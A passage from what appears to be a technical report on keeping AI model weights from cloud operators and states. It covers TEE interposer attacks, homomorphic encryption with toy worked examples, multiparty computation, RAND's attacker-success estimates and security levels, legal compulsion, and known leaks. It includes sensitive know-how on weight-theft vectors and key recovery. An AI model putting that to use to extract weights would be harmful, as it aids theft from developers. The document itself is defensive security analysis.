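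These leaks matter most when a model runs on the main processor. On a GPU, the reads happen inside the GPU's package, where the host can't easily observe them. The host can still learn something about the work in progress from other signals, such as the amount of memory traffic or the use of the cache. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* placed leaks that researchers had reported through features that monitor such signals outside SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD's exclusions therefore cover some software attacks as well as physical ones.

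### Patches and permanent properties

A patch helps a developer only if the host has installed it, and a hostile operator has a reason not to. Attestation reports include firmware versions, so the developer's key server can refuse machines with old firmware, but it has to start doing so as soon as a fix is available. AMD's fixes for Mior and Skyfall were dated August 2026, but customers also depended on BIOS updates from server makers, who in mid-November were still waiting for some of AMD's firmware.

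AMD could address the flaws reported in StackWarp, Fabricked, Mior and Skyfall with new microcode or firmware. The series gives some reason to expect more, and Mior reports that its flaw is unrelated to Fabricked's flaw or the fix for it. A developer who updates promptly is protected against these attacks, but probably shouldn't assume that the next year will be free of new ones.

Deterministic encryption and the lack of freshness checks are built into the processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption on current chips with microcode. SC Media reports that no simple software patch is possible for DDRop.

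One well-known way for new processors to restore freshness is to store a counter for each small block of memory and protect the counters with a tree of checksums whose top stays on the chip. If each block is 64 bytes and each node in the tree covers eight below it, 512 MB of memory needs 8 levels and 1 TB needs 12. A processor may have to check several levels when it reads memory and update them when it writes. Caching reduces this work, but the counters and checksums still take up space and memory traffic. A large model would be especially demanding because it reads all or much of its weights for each token.

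### The adversary who owns the building

Intel and AMD accept the results of the interposer experiments but exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to prevent. Intel's response to TEE.fail leaves unchanged its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for the same reason. Both companies took the same position on DDRop.

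There is a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks. A server in a commercial data centre is behind locked doors, most intruders never get near it, and protecting a terabyte of memory against such attacks would slow the server down for every customer. A trusted execution environment (TEE) that resists software attacks provides most of the protection a developer needs against another customer on the same hardware or a criminal who has stolen an administrator's password.

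But the exclusion assumes that the building's operator is trustworthy. Chuang and colleagues observe that manufacturers designed server TEEs to rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. A cloud company that wants a customer's weights already controls the hypervisor and BIOS, and it can send an employee to install an interposer. Because the company's physical security keeps others out, the employee can work unobserved.

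De Meulemeester and colleagues list other ways to get an interposer into a server, including a dishonest technician, tampering during delivery and a legal order to the operator. The least capable attacker in RAND's ranking, OC1, has a budget of up to $1,000, which would be enough for the parts of either interposer. Physical access to the server is harder to get than the parts, but insiders have it, and states can recruit or compel insiders.

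Like the phone studies, these experiments took place on the researchers' own machines, so they don't show how easily a lone technician could carry out such an attack in a well-run data centre. There, shutting down a server to reach its memory could set off an alert, cameras might record the visit, and the technician would also need control of the host's software. Mior's 1,000 successes measure how reliably the technique works once the attacker has the necessary access, not how often an attacker would get that far undetected. In the Skyfall demonstration, the researchers changed the test machine's operating system to pause while the disk key was exposed, although they say a real attacker could reach the same point by stepping through the program.

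Some operators of TEE-based services now try to verify where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues describe checks that confirm a processor is in a recognised cloud facility, and stricter lists that name the individual processors allowed to receive secrets. These measures would stop a thief from using a key taken from a processor that isn't on the list. They don't help if the adversary is the company that runs the listed machines, because it can attack those processors on site.

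## Computing on encrypted weights: how it works and how fast it is

An interposer works against a trusted execution environment (TEE) because the TEE's processor holds the key. With homomorphic encryption, the key stays off the server. The server adds and multiplies encrypted numbers without decrypting them and produces an encrypted result, so an operator who reads every register and memory cell finds only ciphertext. According to *Updates on HEIR homomorphic encryption* (Kun, 2026), programs built with HEIR, a compiler for homomorphic encryption, reveal nothing about the encrypted data, the results or any value in between to whoever runs them, unless someone breaks the cryptography.

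Memory addresses don't reveal much to the operator either. A homomorphic program can't branch on values it can't read, or use them to pick a row from a table, so it reads memory in the same order for every input of the same length. *Cerium* (2025) describes a system for running language models this way, in which the server can still infer the architecture, the input length and the number of tokens generated.

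### A worked example

Suppose an owner wants an operator to run a layer with two weights, 3 and 2, on the inputs 4 and 5 without learning the weights. A toy scheme based on learning with errors, the problem behind much modern obfuscation, can do this.

The owner's secret key is $s=321$, and all arithmetic is modulo 10,000, which means keeping only the last four digits. To encrypt a number $m$, the owner picks a random $a$ and a small error $e$ and hands over the pair $(a,b)$ with

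$$b=as+100m+e \bmod 10{,}000.$$

1. For the weight 3, the owner picks $a=4567$ and $e=2$, which gives (4567, 6309).
2. For the weight 2, the owner picks $a=8123$ and $e=-1$, which gives (8123, 7682).
3. The operator multiplies the first pair by 4 and the second by 5 and adds them. The result is (8883, 3646).
4. The owner computes $3646-8883\times321=2203$ modulo 10,000, rounds to the nearest hundred and divides by 100. The answer is 22, which is $3\times4+2\times5$.

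The operator has done the layer's arithmetic without learning 3, 2 or 22. A key this small is useless in practice, because anyone could try all 10,000 possibilities. The systems described below typically use keys made of 65,536 small numbers.

### From one layer to a whole network

The example uses additively homomorphic encryption, which lets the operator add ciphertexts and multiply them by numbers it knows. A second layer needs more. Its inputs are the first layer's outputs, which are encrypted, so the operator has to multiply one ciphertext by another:

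$$(b_1-a_1s)(b_2-a_2s)=b_1b_2-(a_1b_2+a_2b_1)\,s+a_1a_2\,s^2.$$

The product has three parts instead of two, because of the new term in $s^2$, and its scale factor has grown from 100 to 10,000. The server reduces the product to two parts using an extra key from the owner, which is in effect an encryption of $s^2$, and restores the scale in a separate step. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that multiplication and these two steps often account for most of the computation.

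The errors also grow. In the example, errors of 2 and −1 became 3, and an error above 50 would have made the owner round to the wrong answer. Multiplying ciphertexts makes the errors grow much faster than adding ciphertexts does. CKKS, the scheme that most encrypted language models use, limits this growth by scaling the ciphertext down after each multiplication, which uses up part of the modulus. With the settings in *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), a ciphertext has room for 13 multiplications in a row.

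The server then has to refresh the ciphertext, a step called bootstrapping. It runs the decryption formula under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key, and gets a new ciphertext of the same value with room for more multiplications. In CKKS this adds a small error. Bootstrapping is also slow, taking about 19 milliseconds per operation on an H100 GPU, according to *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026). When Yu, Soto and colleagues ran one layer of Llama 3 8B on a GPU, bootstrapping took 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds.

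A language model also contains steps that are neither additions nor multiplications, such as exponentials, divisions and inverse square roots. The usual solution is to replace each with a polynomial that is close to it over a limited range. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, give a standard estimate of the degree $d$ that is enough for a maximum error $\tau$:

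$$d\ge h\left(\frac{C}{\tau}\right)^{1/r},$$

where $h$ is half the width of the range, and $C$ and $r$ depend on how smooth the function is. Doubling the range doubles this degree, and a higher degree means more multiplications and more bootstrapping. Language models make this worse because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest, and the polynomial has to cover them all. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, shrink the range by putting fixed extra tokens before the prompt and by rotating the model's internal coordinates, which spreads a large value over many positions.

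Designers choose the range by running the model on sample texts. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that later inputs may still fall outside it, so they add safety margins and checks. Within the range, the approximations can be very good. In *Cachemir*, the approximated Llama 3 8B matched the original model's score for predicting Wikipedia text to two decimal places.

*ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a second encryption scheme, TFHE, for some of these steps. TFHE can look up an encrypted number in a table, so it can handle any function. However, it processes only one number at a time, and a single table is limited to about 11 bits of precision. In a test on softmax, the step that turns 1,024 scores into probabilities, polynomials alone took 44.1 seconds and tables alone took 57.9 seconds. Using polynomials for the exponentials and a table for the single division took 22.2 seconds.

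### Whose secret it is

Whoever holds the decryption key can read everything the server computes from the encrypted data. In most published systems, the user holds the key. The user encrypts a prompt, the server applies weights that it can read, and the user decrypts the answer. *FHEON* (2025) describes readable weights on the server as typical, and Fan and colleagues state that they don't protect the weights. Yu, Soto and colleagues aim to keep the weights secret from the user, but not from the server.

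The privileged adversary could read the weights from these systems as easily as from an ordinary server. CKKS encodes numbers as polynomials, and anyone can undo this encoding because it involves no secret. The weights may still look unfamiliar in memory. In *Cachemir*, the encoded weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up hundreds of gigabytes, compared with 16 GB in the usual format.

To hide the weights from the server, their owner has to encrypt them with the owner's key, as in the example with 3 and 2. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) lists encrypted weights and encrypted queries as the two common arrangements. Encrypted weights are much less common in working software. Zama, a company that makes homomorphic encryption tools, told a user in *Are model weights not encrypted?* that it was focusing on protecting the inference and not the model.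 In *360 Privacy for Machine Learning*, the company explains that encrypting the model takes far more computation than encrypting only the user's data, and recommends running the model on a server that its owner trusts. That advice is sensible for many businesses, but it assumes there is no privileged adversary on the server.

When the weights are encrypted, the model's answers come out encrypted with the owner's key. A thief therefore can't use a copy of the encrypted model, but the owner has to decrypt every answer. A language model produces one token at a time. The owner can decrypt each token and send it back, or the server can feed the encrypted token into the next step and leave the decryption until the end. Decryption takes little computation compared with running the model, so the owner needs only a modest computer, but the service stops whenever that computer is unreachable. Putting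 the key in a TEE beside the server would solve this problem, but it would expose the key, which decrypts all the weights, to the attacks on TEEs.

### What decrypted answers give away

If the owner decrypts the result in the example and returns 22, the operator knows that $4w_1+5w_2=22$. A second query with different inputs would let the operator solve for both weights. Encrypting the weights therefore doesn't stop someone from extracting them from the outputs, as Zama's *Could you specify how much does Concrete ML protect the model?* acknowledges.

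The owner also can't tell from a ciphertext what the operator has put into it. A dishonest operator could send an encrypted weight in place of an answer, and an owner who decrypted and returned it would reveal the weight to the operator. The privileged adversary as defined doesn't tamper with the program, but a hostile cloud company could. Most published systems assume a server that follows the protocol, and *Cerium* notes that homomorphic encryption doesn't by itself prove that the server did the right calculation.

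Returning a decrypted result without rounding it can reveal the secret key. Suppose the owner sends back 2203 unrounded. The operator can then solve $3646-8883s=2203$ modulo 10,000 to get the key, $s=321$. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that CKKS itself has this weakness, because it treats the error as part of the answer. An owner can avoid it by adding fresh noise to the result, and can reduce what answers reveal by returning only the chosen word instead of the scores for every possible word.

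### Splitting the weights between parties

Secure multiparty computation hides the weights by splitting each one into random-looking shares that add up to it, and giving each of several computers one share of every weight. Working modulo 100 with two computers, the owner might split the weight 3 into 58 and 45, and the weight 2 into 91 and 11. To apply these weights to the inputs 4 and 5, the first computer calculates $4\times58+5\times91$, which is 87 modulo 100, and the second calculates $4\times45+5\times11$, which is 35. The two results add up to 122, or 22 modulo 100, which matches $4\times3+5\times2$. Either computer's shares alone are random numbers that reveal nothing about the weights.

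Adding shares is as cheap as ordinary addition. Multiplying two values that are both in shares is harder, because

$$(x_1+x_2)(w_1+w_2)=x_1w_1+x_1w_2+x_2w_1+x_2w_2,$$

and no party has both numbers in the two middle terms. The parties have to exchange masked messages to compute them, and they have to do this in every layer. Fan and colleagues identify this traffic and the constant interaction as the main costs of such systems. *PUMA* (2023) brought the time for LLaMA-7B down to about five minutes per token.

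The security depends on the parties not pooling their shares. Competing companies that fear for their reputations might plausibly keep their shares separate, but this is much less likely if a state wants the weights. A state might legally compel one company to hand over its shares and break into the other, or compel both if they are in the same country. Each server holds its share in memory in readable form, so the attacks that recover weights from one ordinary server would work at each site. The adversary could then add the shares together on its own computer without either company being able to detect it.

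The two thefts don't have to happen at the same time, because the shares normally stay fixed. The parties can refresh them by adding a random number to one share and subtracting it from the other, after which an old share from one site no longer matches a new share from the other. This helps only if the adversary can't reach both sites between two refreshes. Placing the parties in rival countries makes the state's task harder, though an agency capable of OC5 operations may well have access in both.

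The owner could also be one of the parties. No state could then assemble the weights without breaking into the owner's systems, where it would probably find the complete model anyway. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) describes a protocol of this kind, in which a trusted party keeps part of the model and an untrusted host has the rest. The protocol hides the inputs and outputs of the trusted party's layers with masks prepared in advance, so that the host can't solve for the missing weights. Its security proof assumes that the owner has split the model safely. The owner must also stay online and do its share of the computing, which removes some of the reason for renting a cloud server.

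### Measured speeds

The table lists speeds that researchers have reported for language models since late 2025. Every system in it encrypts some or all of the user's text but leaves the weights readable to the server. A language model first processes the prompt, then generates the answer token by token. Most of these studies timed only one of these steps.

| Source | Model | Hardware | What was encrypted | Processing the prompt | Each output token |
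|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cerium* | Llama 3 8B | 8 H100s | 128 tokens | 295 s | Not given |
| *Cerium* | Llama 3 8B | 8 B200s | 128 tokens | 134 s | Not given |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 8 RTX 4090s | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | 85 s | 33 s |
| *Cachemir* | Llama 3 8B | 1 A100 | Whole text, up to 512 tokens | Not given | 97 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 1 H100 | 128 tokens | 366 s | Not given |
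| *TurboFHE* | Llama 3 8B | 1 H100 | 128 tokens | 94.5 s | Not given |
| *TurboFHE* | Llama 3 8B | 8 H100s | 128 tokens | 25.3 s | Not given |
| *TurboFHE* | Llama 3 8B | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 128 tokens | 21.6 s | Not given |

The *Cachemir* figure is the sum of separate timings for the model's parts, not the time of one complete run. *ROSETTA* reports being 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast, which would cut the time per token to between 46 and 64 seconds if the full gain applied. A later version of the system by Park and colleagues seems to process prompts fastest, taking 20 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000s according to *TurboFHE*.

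For comparison, an ordinary server has to read the 16 GB of weights from GPU memory once for each token. This takes about 5 milliseconds on an H100, which reads 3.35 TB per second, and about 8 on an A100. Real servers are somewhat slower than this limit. On these figures, the encrypted token in *Cachemir* took about 12,000 times as long as an ordinary one. *Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20 systems and also found a gap of roughly four orders of magnitude. The difference in cost is probably larger, since an ordinary server can answer many users each time it reads the weights.

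These measurements support the 2025 judgement by Pattern Labs and Anthropic that homomorphic encryption was too immature for AI services. The largest model in the table has 8 billion parameters. If computing time grew in proportion to model size, a model with 400 billion parameters would need about 80 minutes per token at the *Cachemir* rate. Even for the small models, a 400-token answer (about 300 words) would take more than three and a half hours at the 33 seconds per token that Park and colleagues report. Al Badawi and colleagues conclude that the method now works for large models in principle but remains "operationally impractical" for many uses in which a person is waiting. They also found that only a fifth of the systems ran a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted.

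The judgement may not hold for every task. A system that classifies short texts needs only one pass through the model, and some users would accept a 20-second wait for privacy. Smaller models are closer to practical use. For example, Google has published encrypted versions of a recommendation model and a credit-card fraud detector that run on a single processor thread.

Progress has also been fast. Processing 128 tokens on eight H100s took 295 seconds in the first *Cerium* results and 25.3 seconds in *TurboFHE* about a year later, a nearly twelvefold improvement. At that rate, the gap of four orders of magnitude would close in about four years. But some of the gain came from using the GPUs more efficiently, and there may be less room left for that kind of improvement. Automatic planning by You, Yang and colleagues made the *Cerium* algorithm only about 10% faster on eight H100s than the hand-written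 plan did.

Inference would take longer than these figures if the owner also encrypted the weights. When the weights are readable, the server multiplies two encrypted matrices only in the attention step, where the model compares tokens with one another. Encrypting the weights would make nearly every matrix multiplication this slower kind. In the *Cachemir* timings, the multiplications by weights took 0.69 of the 3.02 seconds per layer. If we assume, only for illustration, that encrypting the weights would make those multiplications ten times slower, a token would take about five minutes instead of 97 seconds.

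Memory would be another obstacle. A CKKS ciphertext consists of two polynomials, while an encoded but unencrypted weight needs only one, so encrypting the weights would roughly double the hundreds of gigabytes that *Cachemir* already uses for an 8-billion-parameter model. *TurboFHE* saves space by storing the weights compactly and encoding many of them shortly before use, but a server can't do that with weights it can't read.

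## Expert assessments, official guidance and the record of cases

Computing on encrypted weights is too slow for large models, and trusted execution environments (TEEs) have known gaps. A developer who runs a large model today therefore has to keep plaintext weights somewhere and protect them there. Estimates of how well anyone can protect them against a state rely partly on judgement, because the people who know most about state hacking rarely publish. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights is the most detailed public attempt to collect their views.

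### How RAND reached its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

The researchers used the interviews and published sources to list 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help someone steal weights. They included a method if there was evidence of its use in a real attack, if several experts said it had been used secretly, or if most experts who commented thought it was new but likely. The methods range from guessing passwords to seizing the building by military force.

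The experts then estimated how likely a single operation at each level of operational capacity was to succeed with each method. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, a score of 5 means more than 80%, and the scores in between each cover a range of 20 percentage points. RAND showed the experts draft scores, held workshops where they could debate in person, and settled on rough averages. It disregarded any claim that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a certain kind of attacker could not use a method it had already used.

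The scores assume an average technology company with only basic security, so they probably overstate an attacker's chances against a well-defended AI company. A successful attack in these scores only brings the attacker closer to the weights, since a theft usually takes several steps. The experts disagreed more about states' chances than about those of criminals and amateurs, and more about spying, supply chains and break-ins than about ordinary hacking, so the estimates that matter most for the privileged adversary are among the least certain.

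### What the most capable attackers can do

The table shows some of RAND's scores as chances of success. OC3 covers crime syndicates and insiders, OC4 standard operations by leading states, and OC5 those states' top-priority operations.

| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a software flaw unknown to the vendor | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
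| Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Getting direct physical access to sensitive systems | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Exploiting weak encryption or authentication in access controls | 20–40% | 40–60% | 40–60% |
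| Defeating physically protected hardware | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Extracting the model through its outputs | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

OC5 attackers get the highest score for 20 of the 38 methods, and OC4 attackers for nine. The experts thought even an OC5 attacker was more likely to succeed by bribing someone or finding a spare copy of the weights than by exploiting weak encryption. This fits the argument against relying on encryption at rest, since the cipher is seldom the easiest target.

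Physically protected hardware also scores fairly well in these estimates, but that score applies to tamper-resistant devices such as hardware security modules, not to ordinary server memory, which researchers accessed cheaply with interposers.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in five attempts would be $1-0.7^5$, or about 83%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a defence that stops one may well stop the next.

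RAND gives several reasons its estimates may be too low. States probably know methods that the experts do not, and most state operations never become public. Judging an attack by its price can also be misleading. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but an agency that already has one can reuse it for very little.

### Security Levels 4 and 5

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers of the matching operational capacity. Encryption at rest belongs to the lowest two. At SL1 a company encrypts the weights as best it can, and at SL2 it also keeps all the keys in a key management system. The higher levels focus on the people and machines that can reach decrypted weights. From SL3 onwards, even authorised staff can't read the file directly and must use restricted interfaces.

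| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Machines used for nothing else, in a physically separate space | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices built to run models |
| Connections to the outside | Simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code | The same, plus noise and time delays to hide side-channel signals |
| Data leaving | A hardware limit, for example 5% of the weights' size per year | At most 50 GB per month from an isolated network |
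| People | Guards on every route, and no phones or laptops nearby | Armed guards, and nobody works on the system alone |
| Independent layers of defence | Four | Eight |

SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which the experts overwhelmingly supported. RAND attaches three conditions: the TEE must resist physical attack, the key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and never leave it, and the TEE must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. In 2024 RAND noted that GPUs did not meet the first condition, and the interposer experiments have since shown that server processors don't either.

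A layer of defence is independent if it would still hold after every other layer had failed. If an attacker had a 20% chance of breaking each layer, the probability of breaking all of them would be $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, for four independent layers and about 3 in a million for eight. But this calculation does not apply if one party controls several layers. A hostile cloud company might run the guards, the network and the hypervisor, and would not have to break any of them.

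RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4, partly because a developer's machines need at least a dedicated room. It considered SL5 impossible in 2024 and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

### Limiting what can leave the building

An intruder who can read the weights in memory still has to get them out. Sending $S$ bytes over a connection that carries $R$ bits per second takes

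$$t=\frac{8S}{R}.$$

Transferring a 140 GB model takes about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and about 13 days at 1 megabit per second. At the slower speed, the defender has nearly two weeks to notice the theft, and the intruder has to keep access throughout.

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs only four bits per weight, which would reduce the 140 GB model to 35 GB and the transfer time from 13 days to just over three. It also recommends a large safety margin, because part of a model may be useful on its own and thieves may find better ways to compress it.

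The weights' size helps the defender because a limit on network bandwidth can hinder their theft. Such a limit would not stop the theft of the techniques behind AI models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who studied how to protect these techniques, point out that someone can pass one on in a brief conversation.

Encryption at rest can undo this advantage if the company stores the encrypted file in a less secure place. An intruder who already has that file needs only the 32-byte key, which takes a fraction of a millisecond to send over a 1-megabit-per-second connection. A limit on outbound data therefore works only if the key is as hard to reach as the weights, or if every copy of the file, encrypted or not, is behind the same limit.

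The limit also restricts legitimate use. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 TB, so the SL4 example of 5% per year allows 100 GB of output a year. That is about 3,200 bytes, or roughly 800 tokens of text, per second for the entire installation, far less than a popular service needs. The developer could build many separate installations, each with its own copy and limit, but an intruder who got into several could take a different part of the model from each.

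RAND set the SL5 limit of 50 GB per month with models of a terabyte or more in mind, so it needs revising for smaller models. A 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 35 GB would fit within one month's allowance, although several people would have to review and approve any transfer from the isolated network.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Judging by the arithmetic, both could be right about different systems. A laboratory with a few hundred users could work within a limit of 800 tokens per second, which would be too low for a public chatbot.

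Limits on outbound traffic work best against a remote intruder. A hostile operator can bypass the network by carrying a disk out of the building, or can run the model on site without moving the weights.

### A data centre designed for this adversary

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building designed from the start to meet SL5. It would run trained models but not train them.

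- The designers divide the system into strictly separated parts. If users' requests arrive in one part and the weights are in another, an attacker who takes over the first still has to cross a boundary to reach the weights.
- Data diodes enforce one-way traffic between parts. A diode can be as simple as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can make data flow backwards.
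- Engineers formally verify the most important components and the protocols that connect the parts. They write down exactly what a circuit or protocol may do and prove mathematically that it never does anything else.

These measures have limits. A model has to receive questions and return answers, so data must be able to enter and leave the building. A diode on the outgoing path lets through pieces of the weights as well as answers, so the developer still has to restrict how much leaves and in what form. A proof covers only the behaviour that engineers wrote down, and someone who physically alters a circuit can make it behave differently.

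RAND's design uses simple components with only the features they need, because a small circuit is easier to prove correct than a general-purpose computer. In return, operators have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software would make it hard to adopt a faster way of running models or repair a fault quickly, and a technician could not just walk in to replace a failed GPU. RAND therefore recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that they would not suit most other services.

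RAND now says that proven technologies are enough to build such a centre. Its 2024 judgement that SL5 was impossible was mainly about internet-connected services built from standard products, whereas the new design gives up much of what makes those services convenient. The design is still a proposal. RAND advises beginning detailed design and prototyping, and nobody has shown that a finished building would withstand an attack by a state.

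Even working out what such a building needs is difficult. In *Applying STPA*, Comer and Young (2026) describe using STPA, a method for analysing hazards in complex systems, to plan an AI data centre that could resist a nation-state. They found that only subject-matter experts could make general requirements both specific and accurate.

### Official guidance and developers' own policies

Government guidance on weights is broadly consistent with RAND's levels. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in five countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. They advise organisations to harden the interfaces that give access to weights, isolate the storage that holds them, and protect that storage with hardware where feasible.

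NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted a security guideline specifically for AI data centres, with a reference architecture for their computing environment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that centres for training frontier models are a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. Its threat model includes capable states and sophisticated insiders. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US policy institute IAPS, focuses more on components. It recommends that the US government map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the centres from buying parts from China.

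Guidance does not bind developers, and RAND stresses that its own levels are not a standard either. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of getting companies to adopt stronger security, drawing on seven US compliance schemes in industries such as nuclear power and health care. It rates government-enforced standards highest for security and likely compliance, but also as the heaviest burden on industry. It rates self-regulation with voluntary government help lowest for security. These ratings are qualitative because none of the four approaches has been in place for frontier AI long enough to compare results.

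Developers' policies have usually promised protection against only some attackers. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, introduced in May 2025, was meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most insiders and untargeted campaigns by states. It excluded state operations aimed specifically at the company, and insiders with unusually sophisticated means or access. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 used RAND's security levels, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

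Neither policy set SL5 as a goal, so neither committed its developer to keeping weights from a state that had made stealing them a top priority. Developers revise these policies often, so a customer or regulator needs to check which attackers the version for a particular model covers. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that companies can't protect their most valuable models alone and that the US government has to help.

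### When a state can give the operator orders

A state may not need to break into a data centre if it can lawfully order the operator to cooperate, because the operator already has the powers of a privileged adversary.

In the United States, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government require communications providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. In 2024 Congress extended it to other businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which could include a data centre's owner. The same law set Section 702 to expire in April 2026 unless Congress renewed it, as it had at each earlier deadline. Because Section 702 covers communications, it applies much more clearly to users' text than to a developer's weights.

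A US warrant can also require a provider to hand over stored data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, this applies even if the servers are abroad, but the Act creates no new duty to decrypt. Encryption at rest helps here because a provider that has never held the key can surrender only ciphertext. But if its machines are running the model and an order requires it to copy their memory, it can surrender the decrypted weights too.

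Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 goes further. It allows warrants for interfering with equipment, can oblige communications companies to help, and lets ministers issue notices requiring a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied. In early 2025 the press reported that Britain had sent Apple such a notice about encrypted cloud backups, and Apple stopped offering the feature there. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work.

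An order to a hardware maker could be even more useful, because every TEE accepts firmware that its manufacturer has signed. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the passcode protection on a locked iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. A similar order to a chip maker could produce firmware that passes attestation but lets someone else read the weights, if the developer's key server accepts the new version.

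Some states don't rely on legal procedure. RAND cites Myanmar's 2021 coup, when armed soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. It also describes how US and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read dozens of countries' classified messages for decades.

Orders of this kind are often secret, so the public might never learn that a state had used one to obtain weights. The risk also depends on where a model runs, because a developer that serves foreign customers from data centres in their countries puts decrypted weights within reach of those countries' courts and soldiers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that running models seems to account for a growing share of spending on computing.

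### The record of cases

In 2024 RAND counted one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Both leaks involved people to whom the developer had deliberately given access, so encrypting the developers' disks would not have prevented either.

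Other known intrusions at AI companies did not reach model weights. In 2024 the New York Times reported that an intruder had read messages on an internal OpenAI forum the year before, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its AI data centres. He had pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop and uploaded it to a personal account. An insider who takes text this way can go unnoticed much longer than one who tries to copy hundreds of gigabytes.

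The best-known cases of theft from running memory come from outside AI. The thieves who attacked the US retailer Target in 2013 got in through its heating and ventilation system, according to RAND, and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. Their malware collected card numbers from the memory of Target's tills, where the numbers were briefly unencrypted. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in 2014, let anyone on the internet read up to 64 KB of a vulnerable server's memory at a time. Researchers showed that this was enough to recover private keys.

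These cases show that criminals read secrets from memory when the stored copies are encrypted. They don't show that anyone has stolen a large model this way, and card numbers and keys are tiny compared with a model. Theft of a single key may be the closer parallel. RAND describes how the group Storm-0558 obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge login tokens and get into the accounts of dozens of organisations.

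A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that states have not stolen weights from memory. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that one such theft has happened and that none has, and that the public would learn of a theft 10% of the time. After hearing of no case, they should put the probability of a theft at

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5}\approx 47\%,$$

which is barely lower than before. If the public learned of 90% of thefts, the result would be 9%. The national security experts RAND interviewed thought the true rate for major state operations was low, since the vast majority of those they knew about had never become public. Leaks like LLaMA's are easy to count because the leaker publishes the model, while a state has every reason to keep a stolen copy quiet.

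Thieves may also have had little need to read memory. RAND's experts gave leading states a better than 80% chance of finding a less secure copy of the data at an average company. If developers remove those copies, attacks on the running system will become more attractive.

### Can anyone keep a file in constant use from a leading state?

RAND's experts disagreed widely. At the extremes, some thought the measures in SL3 would stop all attackers, and others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation.

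The optimists can point to the private keys of root certificate authorities, the organisations whose signatures let web browsers recognise genuine sites. Like model weights, those keys are extremely valuable and in use, yet they are kept in devices that sign data without releasing them. RAND wants similar devices for AI models, which would accept a prompt and return an answer but have no command for exporting weights. Most people who use a model never need to see its weights, so they would lose little.

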